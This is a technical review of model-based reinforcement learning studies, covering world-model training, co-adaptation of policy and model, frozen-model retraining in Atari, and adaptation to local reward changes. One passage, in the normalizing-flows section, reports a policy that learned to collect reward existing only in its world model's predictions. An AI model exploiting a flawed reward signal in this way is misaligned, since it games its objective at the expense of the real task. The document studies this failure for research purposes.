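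### The performance case for joint training

TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods across 104 control tasks with a single set of training parameters, and it did so with about 5 million weights, compared with 20 million for the DreamerV3 agents in the same tests. On a task that requires picking up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other agents failed to learn within the budget. When Hansen and colleagues trained one agent on 80 tasks, its average score rose with size:

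| Number of weights | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 70.6 |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accordingly counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

These results show that an agent with shared gradients can perform very well and be scaled up, but not that the shared gradients are responsible, because TD-MPC2 also differs from DreamerV3 in its planner, networks and value targets. On ten tasks with camera images, the two agents performed about equally. Hansen and colleagues' ablations cover the actor, the normalisation, the form of the losses and the number of value heads, but they don't list a version that blocks only the value gradient. The closest evidence comes from the TD-MPC-based agents in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic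 Environment Models*, which failed on humanoid tasks without a value-aware loss and failed equally without a state target.

JOWA provides a more direct test. Its training has two stages. First, the image encoder learns to turn each frame into 36 discrete codes, and the transformer learns to predict the next frame's codes, the sign of the reward and the end of the game. Then the encoder stays frozen while the transformer and all its heads train on

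$$\mathcal{L}=0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}$$

Both terms update the transformer, so value errors reach the dynamics model, but they can't change how JOWA encodes a single image. Cheng and colleagues wanted the transformer to learn representations and decisions together. They also expected the world-model loss to stabilise training, because temporal-difference learning tends to become less stable in large networks.

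They trained variants with 40 million weights on six games and scored them on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores:

| Training of the transformer | Score |
|---|---|
| World-model and value losses | 1.123 |
| Value loss only | 0.659 |
| World-model loss only, with value gradients blocked | 0.307 |

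In the last variant the value head still learned, but only from features that the transformer had developed for predicting frames, rewards and endings. Those features were evidently a poor basis for values, though a larger head might have extracted more from them. The middle variant has no trained world model to plan with, which may explain part of its deficit. In a separate test on 15 games, planning raised the score of a model of this size from 0.271 to 0.371.

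Differences in setup could explain why this result seems to conflict with the DreamerV3 ablation, in which blocking reward and value gradients did less damage than blocking reconstruction gradients. DreamerV3 learns one task at a time and keeps collecting data with its current policy, while JOWA learns several games at once from fixed recordings. The value gradients blocked in DreamerV3 were also weak to begin with, since they came only from replayed data, whereas JOWA gives the value loss ten times the weight of the world-model loss.

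Both studies find that task signals alone train a large world model poorly, but they differ on how much value gradients add. JOWA is the best evidence that these gradients can add a great deal, though that evidence comes from a single model size and six games.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a method closer to Dreamer's, replacing half of each training batch with partly imagined play. The score fell from 1.123 to 0.464. They suggest that prediction errors accumulated over the imagined steps, or that their value loss penalised unfamiliar actions too heavily. Blocking value gradients prevents the critic's training from degrading the world model, but the critic can still learn from the model's inaccurate predictions.

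### Five sizes of TD-MPC2 on one running task

Even if joint training improves average performance, accurate reward predictions may hide a poor dynamics model. In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis (2026) examined this by testing the five published TD-MPC2 agents that Hansen and colleagues had trained on 80 tasks. She used one of those tasks, making a simulated cheetah run.

Her measure starts from a recorded state, the next five actions and the state that really followed. The dynamics model predicts a latent state $\hat z$ from the first state and the actions, and the encoder turns the real final state into $z'$. The measure then compares the two through a set of functions $\phi$, each of which reads one number from a latent state:

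$$e_\phi=\frac{|\phi(\hat z)-\phi(z')|}{\sigma_\phi}$$

Here $\sigma_\phi$ is the standard deviation of $\phi(z')$ across the recorded examples, so an error of 1 is as large as the typical variation between real states. The full measure uses 18 functions, which are the agent's reward and value heads and the 16 directions in which the encoded real states vary most. Vakalis takes the root mean square of the error over all functions and examples.

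In the vacuum cleaner example with the hidden error, the value head gives 5 for both the predicted and the real place, so the value part of the measure is zero. The two places differ along $y$, however, and one of the 16 directions could register that. With the compensating errors, the head gives 5.0 for the predicted state and 6.0 for the real one, so the measure shows an error even though the robot's estimate of 5.0 is right. The measure therefore captures disagreement between predicted and encoded states, some of it through the learned heads, so it doesn't test the dynamics model alone.

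| Weights | Return | Dynamics error (full measure) | Reward error | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.65 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.78 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.67 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.73 |

The Bellman residual measures the error in predicted reward and next value together. In these agents it consists almost entirely of value error.

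The largest agent hardly runs at all. Its reward error is the highest of the five but still small in absolute terms, while its dynamics error is about seven to nine times that of the three middle sizes. Across the five agents, the rank correlation between dynamics error and return is $-0.90$, where $-1$ would mean exactly opposite orders. The correlation with return is only $-0.30$ for reward error and $-0.10$ for the Bellman residual, the two conventional measures. The agent that runs best, with 19 million weights, has the second-highest value on both.

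Vakalis's appendix weakens the case that value-based checks miss what matters for planning, because it shows that most of her measure's advantage came from scaling the errors. When she divided the reward errors by their normal variation, as her measure does, their correlation with return also became $-0.90$. Combining the normalised reward and value errors gave $-1.00$, slightly better than the full measure. Scaling matters because a head whose outputs range only from 4.9 to 5.1 can have a tiny error and still be unable to distinguish good states from bad ones.

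The failure was partly visible in the conventional measures, since the largest agent has by far the highest Bellman residual. Five agents on one task is also a small sample. All five ran badly compared with a DreamerV3 agent trained on this task alone, which scores 614 from body measurements. The test unrolls the dynamics model for five steps, while TD-MPC2 normally trains and plans with three, so some of the error may come from steps the planner doesn't use.

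The largest agent fails only on some tasks, which is easy to miss in an average over 80. On two related tasks, walking and reaching for a target, it scored about 800 to 930 with low dynamics error. Vakalis didn't replace any module, so we can't tell from her results whether the dynamics model, the value head or a mismatch between them caused the collapse.

She also compared LeWM, a world model that has no reward or value head and so receives no value gradients, with a TD-MPC2 agent trained only on running. Probes predicting the same physical measurements from each model had an error of 0.38 for LeWM and 0.84 for TD-MPC2, and the gap persisted with a different kind of probe. The result is consistent with value gradients making a model represent facts that don't affect value less well, but the two systems differ in many other ways, including their inputs, and LeWM had no running task.

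### One-way and mutual dependence

The two designs respond differently when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose the one-number agent has finished training, with $m=2$ in the dynamics model and $w=4$ in the value head. Both are correct, and the output is 8. Then the value of the same outcome rises to 10. With a stop-gradient between the modules, $m$ stays at 2 and $w$ rises to 5. Without one, a single training step of size 0.05 moves $w$ to 4.2 and $m$ to 2.4. The output is then 10.08, which is almost exactly right, but the change in value has also altered the dynamics model's prediction, which is now 2.4 even though the next latent state is still 2.

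In this example, a latent-prediction loss would again return $m$ to 2 while $w$ continued to 5, but the prediction would be wrong in the meantime.

With a stop-gradient, the value head depends on the world model but not the reverse, while shared gradients make each depend on the other. If the world model makes a wrong prediction in an agent with a complete stop-gradient, the cause must lie in the data, the model's capacity or the world model's own losses, including the reward loss. In TD-MPC2, an earlier error in the value head may also have caused the wrong prediction, and later training may since have corrected that error.

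## Atari agents: freezing the world model and retraining the policy

A stop-gradient can prevent value errors from directly changing a world model's weights, but the policy still determines what experience the world model learns from. If co-adaptation can happen through that experience alone, a world model should work better for the policy that collected its data than for a new one. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested five agents by freezing their world models and training new policies inside them.

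In Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins, so the return for a game lies between $-21$ and 21. Each agent had 100,000 steps of real play, about two hours. It repeatedly collected real play, trained the world model on it, and improved the policy on play simulated by the world model. Lu and colleagues then froze the final world model and used the agent's usual learning procedure to train a new policy and critic. The new policy never trained on the real game and played it only at the end, for 20 test games.

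| Agent | What its world model predicts | Original policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Latent states, with a recurrent network | $-5.5$ | $-20.9$ |
| DIAMOND | Pixels, by turning noise into a picture step by step | 19.7 | $-9.6$ |
| TWISTER | Latent states, with a transformer | 17.7 | $-13.3$ |
| Simulus | Discrete codes for parts of the picture | 20.8 | $-11.6$ |
| STORM | Latent states, with a transformer | 18.7 | $-21.0$ |

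Random play scores $-20.7$, so the new policies of DreamerV3 and STORM had learned essentially nothing. DreamerV3's score dropped the least only because its original policy was weak and left little room to fall. Coordinate freedom doesn't explain the drops, since a new policy can learn to work with whatever latent coordinates the frozen model uses.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test on all 26 games of the same benchmark, but left out the DIAMOND agent, which would have needed about 17 days of compute time per game. The new policies did worse in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. The few ties were in Freeway and Private Eye, where neither policy made real progress. STORM's new policies scored zero in every test episode in 13 games, including Krull, where random play earns about 1,600 points. Scoring below random play suggests that these policies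 had settled on some useless fixed behaviour.

### The same models with a different player

Lu and colleagues examined what the frozen models predicted by connecting each one to an outside controller, a policy trained on the real game independently of the five agents. The model produced a frame, the controller chose an action, and the cycle repeated for up to 512 steps.

The imagined games looked consistent under the agents' own policies. Under the outside controller, the ball vanished in DreamerV3's model and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. TWISTER's model produced impossible bounces off the paddle, the ball in Simulus's model reversed direction for no reason, and the paddle in STORM's model did not respond to actions. These are single examples, but the same kinds of failure recurred across the models.

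The outside controller had trained on the real game, so a beginner's mistakes can't explain all of the models' failures. The games stayed consistent with the original policies, but that doesn't prove the models were accurate for those policies. A policy can hide a world model's errors by never entering the situations where they occur, much as MuZero's policy prior keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well. Lu and colleagues judged the games by eye and did not count failures, so the test shows what kinds of error exist but not how much more often they occur with an outside controller.

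### Freezing the world model partway through training

Lu and colleagues suggest that such an agent doesn't need a world model that is reliable everywhere. The model may only need to act as a "local data augmentor", which produces extra training data similar to the current policy's play and keeps adjusting as that play changes. If so, an agent should get worse when its world model stops learning, even if it keeps its original policy.

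They tested this by freezing the world models after 50%, 75% or 100% of the usual training budget. The agents kept collecting real play and training their policies up to 150% of the budget.

| World model | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never frozen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Frozen at 50% | $-19.0$ | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | $-7.2$ |
| Frozen at 75% | $-21.0$ | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
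| Frozen at 100% | $-21.0$ | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

They conclude that the results give the hypothesis "partial support". Freezing hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, had what they call a weaker effect on TWISTER, and didn't hurt Simulus. They describe STORM's results as irregular, but its final returns rise steadily as the freeze comes later, as the hypothesis predicts. DIAMOND shows the reverse order, since the latest freeze hurt performance the most.

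The table gives a single return for each setting, so much of this pattern may be noise. Simulus scored 14.8 without any freeze, compared with 20.8 in the main experiment. If returns can vary by six points without an intervention, DIAMOND's loss of 4.6 points from the earliest freeze is weak evidence of an effect. DreamerV3's loss of 20 points or more is much less likely to be noise.

When the world model was frozen at the end of the usual budget, the original policies of Simulus and STORM kept training and still scored 18.9 and 20.0. New policies trained from scratch in models frozen at the same stage reached only $-11.6$ and $-21.0$. So in these two agents, the frozen model was good enough to maintain a good policy but not to produce one. DreamerV3's original policy collapsed once its model was frozen, which suggests that this pair worked only while the model kept learning from the policy's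 latest games.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the new policies, because only the original ones kept adding real games to the agent's memory, so only their imagined play could start from situations they had just reached.

### Co-adaptation without shared gradients

DIAMOND is the clearest case for studying how a policy and a world model come to depend on each other. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) describe its three networks in *Diffusion for World Modeling*. One predicts the next frame, another predicts the reward and the end of the game, and the third contains the policy and value heads, with its own layers for reading images. The third network trains entirely on imagined play, and its errors don't update the other two. After each round of real play, the world model trains on all the data the agent has collected so far.

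The policy and critic can therefore influence DIAMOND's world model only through the games the agent plays. DIAMOND still lost 29 points when it had to start again with a new policy. Any dependence of its world model on the old policy and critic must come from the data, so blocking gradients is not enough to prevent co-adaptation. DreamerV3's result is harder to interpret because its critic's errors on replayed data can also reach the encoder, as the previous section explained.

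Suppose the vacuum cleaner's policy always turns left in the hallway. Its world model becomes accurate for the rooms on the left but has little data on those on the right, where it wrongly predicts thick dust. In normal training, if the policy started to favour the right, the robot would soon go there and find a clean floor, and the next update of the world model would correct the prediction. If the world model is frozen, the error remains, and training rewards a new policy for turning right to collect dust that isn't there.

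The first half of this mechanism, a model falling behind a changing policy, also appears in language agents that call software tools. *ObsSpec* (2026) uses a world model to guess a tool's output so that the agent can continue before the real output arrives. The study froze one copy of this model after 100 steps of policy training and kept updating another. The frozen copy's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower than the updated copy's at step 200 and 9.1 points lower at step 500. The frozen copy had also trained for less time, which may account for part of the gap.

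### Unfamiliar states as a rival explanation

Return can drop after retraining because the new policy visits states that the world model was never trained on, even if the two modules had not adjusted to each other's quirks. In that case, any new policy would fail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between model bias, which is error on the kind of data the model trained on, and distribution shift, which occurs when the policy moves to states outside that data.

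The two explanations overlap in an agent like DIAMOND, because the policy affects the model by determining which states it is trained on. But they lead to different predictions. Training the model on broader data should fix the problem if unfamiliar states are the only cause. If the original policy has also adapted to its model's errors, it should keep an advantage over new policies even in familiar states.

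The states an untrained policy reaches can't have been entirely new to DIAMOND's world model, because its training data include the original policy's early games. But a new policy can play badly in different ways from the original, and many situations could appear only once or not at all in 100,000 steps.

Each agent had only one training run, so the size of each drop is uncertain. The spreads that Lu and colleagues report measure variation across the 20 test games, not across training runs. DIAMOND's new policy, for example, averaged $-9.6$ with a standard deviation of 12.6 across its games. The direction of the result is much more certain, because the new policy did worse for all five Pong agents and in 93 of the 104 combinations of agent and game in the larger test.

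### World models without a partner, and a loss for the ball

Lu and colleagues also trained world models on a fixed set of recordings, with no policy learning alongside them. All the recordings came from their DIAMOND agent's training on Pong. They used these models to test a remedy for the vanishing ball. The ball is so small that a world model can leave it out at almost no cost to its average picture error, so they added a loss that counts only the ball's pixels:

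$$L_{\text{ball}}=\frac{1}{\max(1,|B|)}\sum_{p\in B}(x_p-\hat x_p)^2$$

Here $B$ is the set of pixels the ball covers, $|B|$ is their number, $x_p$ is the true brightness of pixel $p$, and $\hat x_p$ is its predicted brightness. A segmentation program located the ball in the recordings. Dividing by $|B|$ averages the error over the ball alone, and keeping the denominator at 1 or more avoids division by zero when no ball is visible. If the ball covers 4 of a frame's 4,096 pixels, a prediction that omits it adds about 0.1% of the average error on those pixels to the frame's average error. With a weight of 0.1, the new term adds 10%, about a hundred times as much.

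Lu and colleagues compared the models by training the same kind of new policy in each, directly on the frames that model generated. Each column for fixed recordings is an average over three trained world models, while the first column is based on only one.

| Agent | World model trained with its policy | Fixed recordings | Fixed recordings and ball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | $-21.0$ | $-19.2$ | $-13.4$ |
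| DIAMOND | $-19.7$ | $-9.6$ | $-1.0$ |
| TWISTER | $-8.4$ | $-20.3$ | $-8.3$ |
| Simulus | $-9.3$ | $-16.8$ | $-5.1$ |
| STORM | $-21.0$ | $-21.0$ | $-21.0$ |

The second column weakens the case for co-adaptation. These world models were never trained alongside a learning agent, but new policies trained in them still did badly. Evidently, a world model can be bad for training policies even when it hasn't co-adapted with an agent.

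DIAMOND allows a closer comparison, because its models in the first two columns learned from the same agent's recordings with the same number of updates. A new policy did about 10 points worse with the model that had been trained alongside its policy than with the other model. Co-adaptation could explain this difference, but so could the other model having all the recordings from the start. The difference could also be due to chance, since only one model was jointly trained.

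A new policy's return depends on the learning procedure as well as the world model. With the same jointly trained DIAMOND model, a new policy reached $-9.6$ using DIAMOND's own procedure in the first experiment, but $-19.7$ using a different procedure.

The choice of recordings also has a large effect, but neither set was better for every model. When Lu and colleagues replaced DIAMOND's recordings with the same amount of STORM's, policies trained in Simulus's model improved from $-16.8$ to 1.0, without any ball loss, but policies trained in DIAMOND's model fell from $-9.6$ to $-19.7$.

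The ball loss raised the return by 5.8 to 12.0 points in four of the five agents. The recordings stayed the same, so better coverage can't explain the gain, and part of the problem must be what the models failed to learn from frames they did see. STORM didn't benefit. Lu and colleagues point out that its main defect is poor response to actions, which a sharper picture of the ball wouldn't fix.

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Lu and colleagues chose each agent's weight for the ball loss using the same returns they reported. The weight also has a large effect, since 0.01 raised DIAMOND's return from $-9.6$ to $-1.0$, while 1 lowered it to $-20.8$. Even the best policies remained far below a return of 21, and the method requires a person to know in advance which object matters.

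### Frozen world models that do support new policies

Two hours of recordings can be enough to train a useful frozen world model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) trained world models on 100,000 recorded steps from each of 26 Atari games, as many as Lu and colleagues used. The recordings came from an expert policy that had learned in the real games. New policies trained only inside the world models reached a median score of 0.770, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. Kim did not train the world models alongside a learning policy or correct them while the new policies trained.

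*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) goes further by separating the policy that collects data from the policy that does the task. In its agents, based on DreamerV3, an exploration policy seeks out, for example, surprising or rarely visited states. A second policy learns the task in imagination, and neither its gradients nor its actions affect the world model. On 25 simulated control tasks with body measurements as input, many of the exploration methods matched agents trained directly on the task. In Craftax, a game of survival and crafting with image input, the best method reached only 51% of the directly trained agent's score.

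At least in the simpler tasks, a policy can succeed in a world model that was trained without it. This suggests that coverage is the more important factor, since exploration is meant to broaden the data. But exploration doesn't guarantee sufficient coverage in a richer world, as the Craftax result shows.

*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct contrast to the results of Lu and colleagues. Its world model uses an encoder that can be run backwards, so the encoder loses no information about the image. Li, Park and colleagues compared this model with several others on a version of the Atari game Boxing in which the opponent often acts at random. The training data contained about 930,000 steps from ten successive stages of one agent's training. They trained each world model, froze it, and then trained a policy inside it for 20,000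 updates.

Each policy started as a clone trained to copy the recorded actions, and a penalty discouraged it from moving too far from that starting point. The table shows average returns over three complete training runs.

| World model | Return after training in the frozen model |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 77.4 |
| DreamerV3, with a memory of three frames | 64.5 |
| JEDI | 53.9 |
| SMWM | 40.8 |
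| LeWM | $-35.2$ |

The clones in the normalizing-flow runs had scored between 7.7 and 10.6, so nearly all of that model's final return came from training inside the world model. In the Boxing test by Lu and colleagues, DreamerV3's original policy scored 82.7 and the new one $-0.7$, about the level of random play. The contrast shows that a frozen world model of DreamerV3's type can train a good policy, but the two experiments differ in many ways. Li and colleagues had about nine times as much data, from weak and strong players, and their policies started from a clone and were kept near it by a penalty. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Because the penalty limits how far a policy can move from the recorded play, these results don't show that the frozen models could have trained a new policy from scratch without it.

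LeWM's policies ended far below their clones in all three runs, despite the same protections. LeWM predicts a single next latent state even when the opponent's random actions make several possible. After 20 imagined steps, its states were about 77 times as far from the training data as real future states were, on a measure that compares averages and spreads. For the normalizing flow, the ratio was about 1.3. This drift can't fully explain the failure, because JEDI drifted much further in relative terms and its policies still learned well.

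Li and colleagues also found a policy that seems to have learned to collect reward that existed only in the world model's predictions. They retrained SMWM, another model that predicts a single next state, on images with added noise. By the end of policy training, the policy collected an average imagined reward of 0.362 per step, against 0.135 in the run without noise, and it had moved further from its clone. Its real return was only 15.9, against 54.6 without noise. This is one run of each kind, but it matches the example of the vacuum cleaner's imagined dust in that the world model predicted more reward, the real game gave less, and no new data arrived to correct the predictions.

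### A control that could separate partner from coverage

DIAMOND would suit a decisive experiment because its policy reads pixels, so an engineer can move the policy to another world model without a mismatch in latent coordinates. The engineer would first train a second world model on the same recordings as the original, in the same order, but with different random starting weights. Both models would then have the same coverage, but only the original would have been used to train the policy. If the policy kept its return when trained further in its own frozen model but lost it in the other, it must have adapted to its own model's particular errors.

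A second comparison would test whether unfamiliar states caused the drop. The engineer would train two world models on equal amounts of data, one on the original agent's games and the other on games by many unrelated policies, from beginners to experts, and then train new policies in each. If unfamiliar states were the cause, the broader data should remove most of the drop. Keller and colleagues use a similar design with a simulated walker, comparing models trained on exploration data with one trained on data from an agent rewarded only for standing.

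Both comparisons would need several training runs per condition, because a difference of five or ten points isn't reliable with only one run. Both could also come out positive, since a policy can adapt to its model's errors, and the data it collects can leave the model poorly trained for other policies.

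## Changing the reward in one place: tests on MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer

Lu and colleagues kept the reward fixed and gave each frozen world model a new policy. The opposite experiment keeps the agent and changes the reward in one place. An agent whose knowledge of the world is separate from its knowledge of reward needs to learn only the new reward. Its behaviour should then change everywhere, even in places it hasn't revisited.

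Behavioural neuroscientists have long applied this logic to animals. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals to press a lever for a reward, then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with only moderate training pressed less, although they had learned nothing new about the lever. A habit would have continued, because it links the lever to pressing without representing the outcome. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* found the same reduction in briefly trained mice that had just drunk their fill of the flavour they were working for. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* gives the usual computational explanation, in which the brain combines a learned map of outcomes with separately learned values for those outcomes.

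### Two end points and a one-way zone

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned this logic into Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test for artificial agents. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The agent can enter a zone around T1 but cannot leave it. It can receive a reward only at the end points.

| | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
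|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| Phase 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around T1 |
| Phase 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

During Phase 2 the agent can learn that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. An agent that has an accurate model and plans thoroughly should still head for T2 from everywhere outside the zone as soon as Phase 3 begins.

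The cut changes the best action almost everywhere because discounting is weak relative to the size of the grid. Van Seijen and colleagues used a gridworld of 25 by 4 cells and a discount factor of 0.97, which halves the value of a reward for every 23 steps of delay. In Phase 1, T1 is therefore the better choice unless T2 is about 23 steps closer. After the cut, T2 is better unless T1 is about 23 steps closer. Hardly any cell is that much closer to one end point than to the other.

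To score an agent, they paused training at intervals during Phase 3, started the agent roughly midway between the end points, and recorded the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which it reached T2 in time. The LoCA regret is

$$\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that failed every episode for 2,000 steps and then always succeeded would have a regret of 2,000. In the gridworld, an agent that learned a one-step model and fully replanned at every step had a regret of 0, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. Sarsa, a method that learns the values of actions directly and has no world model, had a regret of 14,920.

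MuZero's best regret on a version of MountainCar with two end points was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. With other settings, MuZero's regret ranged from 2,460 to 6,120. The earlier phases clearly helped, because the best MuZero agent had a regret of 15,210 when it learned the new task from scratch. But MuZero still fell short of the ideal on this very simple problem.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that 2,240 should not be read as most of the way to ideal behaviour. In Phase 3 the agent sees the whole environment again, so its speed there depends on many things besides its world model. Their revised test measures the average return during Phase 2, and they count an agent as adaptive only if it comes close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases. They keep Phase 3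 as a check that the agent can learn the new task at all.

### Values that do not spread

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple model-based agents in the gridworld, where a quarter of moves now went in a random direction. The agents stored a separate table entry for each state, or for each state and action. All three learned Phase 1 about equally well.

Two of the agents used the same one-step model and differed only in planning. The one that used its model to update the value of a randomly chosen state at each step adapted, while the one that updated only the value of its current state failed to adapt. The second agent never left the zone during Phase 2, so the values of states outside it still reflected T1's old reward of 4. This is the first failure mode, since the world model had the new reward and the dynamics right and only the values were out of date.

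Wan and colleagues think a variant of this problem partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero's value targets include search estimates, which stay unchanged in the replay buffer of past experience. During Phase 2 the agent runs no new searches outside the zone, so it keeps training on the old targets for states there.

A fresh search in Phase 3 can't easily make up for this. Reaching an end point in MountainCar takes 80 to 120 steps. MuZero ran 50 simulations per move, and each one deepens the search tree by at most one step, so the search has to rely on the value head's outdated estimates. This explanation fits MuZero's design, but neither group tested it by giving MuZero fresh targets.

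### A dynamics model that absorbs the old policy

The remaining gridworld agent updated randomly chosen states, like the successful one, but it used a two-step model. For each state and action, it learned the total reward over the next two steps, $\hat r_2$, and the probability of each state at the end of them, $\hat p_2$. With enough experience, these estimates approach the averages

$$\hat r_2(s,a)\approx R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid s')\,R(s',b)$$
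$$\hat p_2(s''\mid s,a)\approx\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid s')\,p(s''\mid s',b)$$

Here $p$ and $R$ are the true dynamics and rewards, $s'$ is the intermediate state, and $b$ is the second action. In this second failure mode, the model's input contains only the first action. The policy chooses the second, so the prediction implicitly depends on the policy.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is in a corridor of nine cells, with T1 beyond cell 1 on the left and T2 beyond cell 9 on the right. In Phase 1 it learns to go left from every cell. Occasionally it tries going right from cell 5, which takes it to cell 6, and then its policy takes it back to cell 5. A one-step model learns that going right from cell 5 leads to cell 6, while the two-step model learns that it leads back to cell 5.

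Now T1 drops to 1. The agent plans by repeating the update

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Big(\hat r_2(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s''}\hat p_2(s''\mid s,a)\,V(s'')\Big)$$

The expression in brackets for going right from cell 5 is $0.97^2\,V(5)\approx 0.94\,V(5)$, which is less than $V(5)$, so the robot never chooses to go right there. The same holds in every cell except cell 9, where a single step reaches T2. If we ignore rare double steps to the right, the model contains no route from the middle of the corridor to T2, and the robot continues to T1.

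Each of these predictions is correct for a robot that goes right once and then follows its old policy. The reward predictions are correct too, so checking only the reward head would not reveal a problem. The agent has recomputed every value, but the old reward still affects behaviour because it shaped the policy, and the policy shaped the dynamics model. Since the model is a table, shared weights and gradients do not cause this effect.

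The corridor robot continues to T1, but in the gridworld, with its random moves, the two-step agent didn't. It mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, as did the agent that updated only its current state. Sarsa scored higher than both in Phase 2 because it still went to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured how the problem grows with the number of steps a model predicts at once:

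| Model | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Longer predictions helped agents learn a single task faster but made them worse at adapting. With the five-step model, all the earlier experience brought no benefit. (The one-step agent's regret isn't zero because all three agents updated only the value of the current state.)

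MuZero's dynamics model receives an action at every step, so it doesn't have this particular defect. But its accuracy still depends on the policy it trained under, as He and colleagues found. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe a more extreme form of this dependence. If $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the true probability of the next state, recordings of a policy $\pi$ follow the average

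$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da$$

In states where the policy almost always takes the same action, a model can ignore its action input, predict the average outcome, and fit the data almost as well as the true dynamics do.

Nam and colleagues trained world models on recordings of experts pushing a block to a target. When the experts were far from the block, they always moved towards it. In those regions, a model trained on these recordings responded less to the action it received, and it did badly when the goal was to avoid the block, even though that requires only familiar positions and movements. Changes of goal caused failures in several kinds of model, including some that received the true state instead of images, so poor encoders can't be the whole explanation. Recordings with more varied actions should correct this kind of model, but not a two-step model, which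 would just average over the more varied behaviour.

### Stale rewards or forgotten ones

Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet. PlaNet chooses actions by searching for the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and has no value head or policy. Both agents controlled a two-jointed arm from camera images and earned reward for keeping its tip on one of two targets.

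Each agent ran in two versions. One kept all its past experience in the replay buffer, and the other emptied the buffer at every change of phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. Emptying the buffer gave the agent a hint about the change that it wouldn't normally get. Neither version of either agent adapted in Phase 2, even with the best settings from a systematic search.

Maps of the predicted reward at each arm position showed two causes. With the full buffer, the reward head overestimated the reward at T1 because it was still training on records from when the reward there was 4. This is the third failure mode, interference from old data. With the emptied buffer, the reward head predicted T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. This is the fourth failure mode, catastrophic forgetting, which happens when training a neural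 network on new data changes weights that its other predictions depend on.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) later reported that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of Phase 2. A reward head that minimises squared error would predict 2.5 if half of its T1 examples were old, since $(4+1)/2=2.5$. T1 would then still look better than T2. The prediction would fall below 2 only once less than a third of the T1 examples were old. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 correctly predicted about 1 for T1 but forgot the reward at T2.

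Wan and colleagues modified a simpler agent, linear Dyna, which learns a linear model and updates its values using experience simulated by that model. They coded its inputs so that learning about one state affected predictions for only a few others. The modified agent adapted almost perfectly on MountainCar, even with random moves added, but a version with neural networks failed at every buffer size they tried. The main obstacle therefore seems to be interference among the world model's predictions, rather than between the world model and the value function.

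### Two repairs

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which experiences the agent deletes from its replay buffer. They first train a small network on random play to place states that are one action apart close together. When the agent records a new experience and the buffer already holds enough experiences from nearby states, the agent deletes the oldest of these. New records from T1 therefore replace old ones from T1, and records from elsewhere remain. For PlaNet and DreamerV2, which train on sequences, the method blanks out the outdated rewards but keeps the rest of each sequence, so the dynamics model can still learn from it.

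With this local forgetting, both agents adapted and came close to the best possible return in Phase 2. A neural Dyna agent on MountainCar also adapted, with about 30,000 stored experiences instead of 4.5 million. The tests covered only reward changes in environments that are easy to explore; in the arm task, a goal was only about 25 actions away on average. Deleting old records could also be harmful if a change later reversed. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related trade-off by comparing permanent and recurring changes in dynamics.

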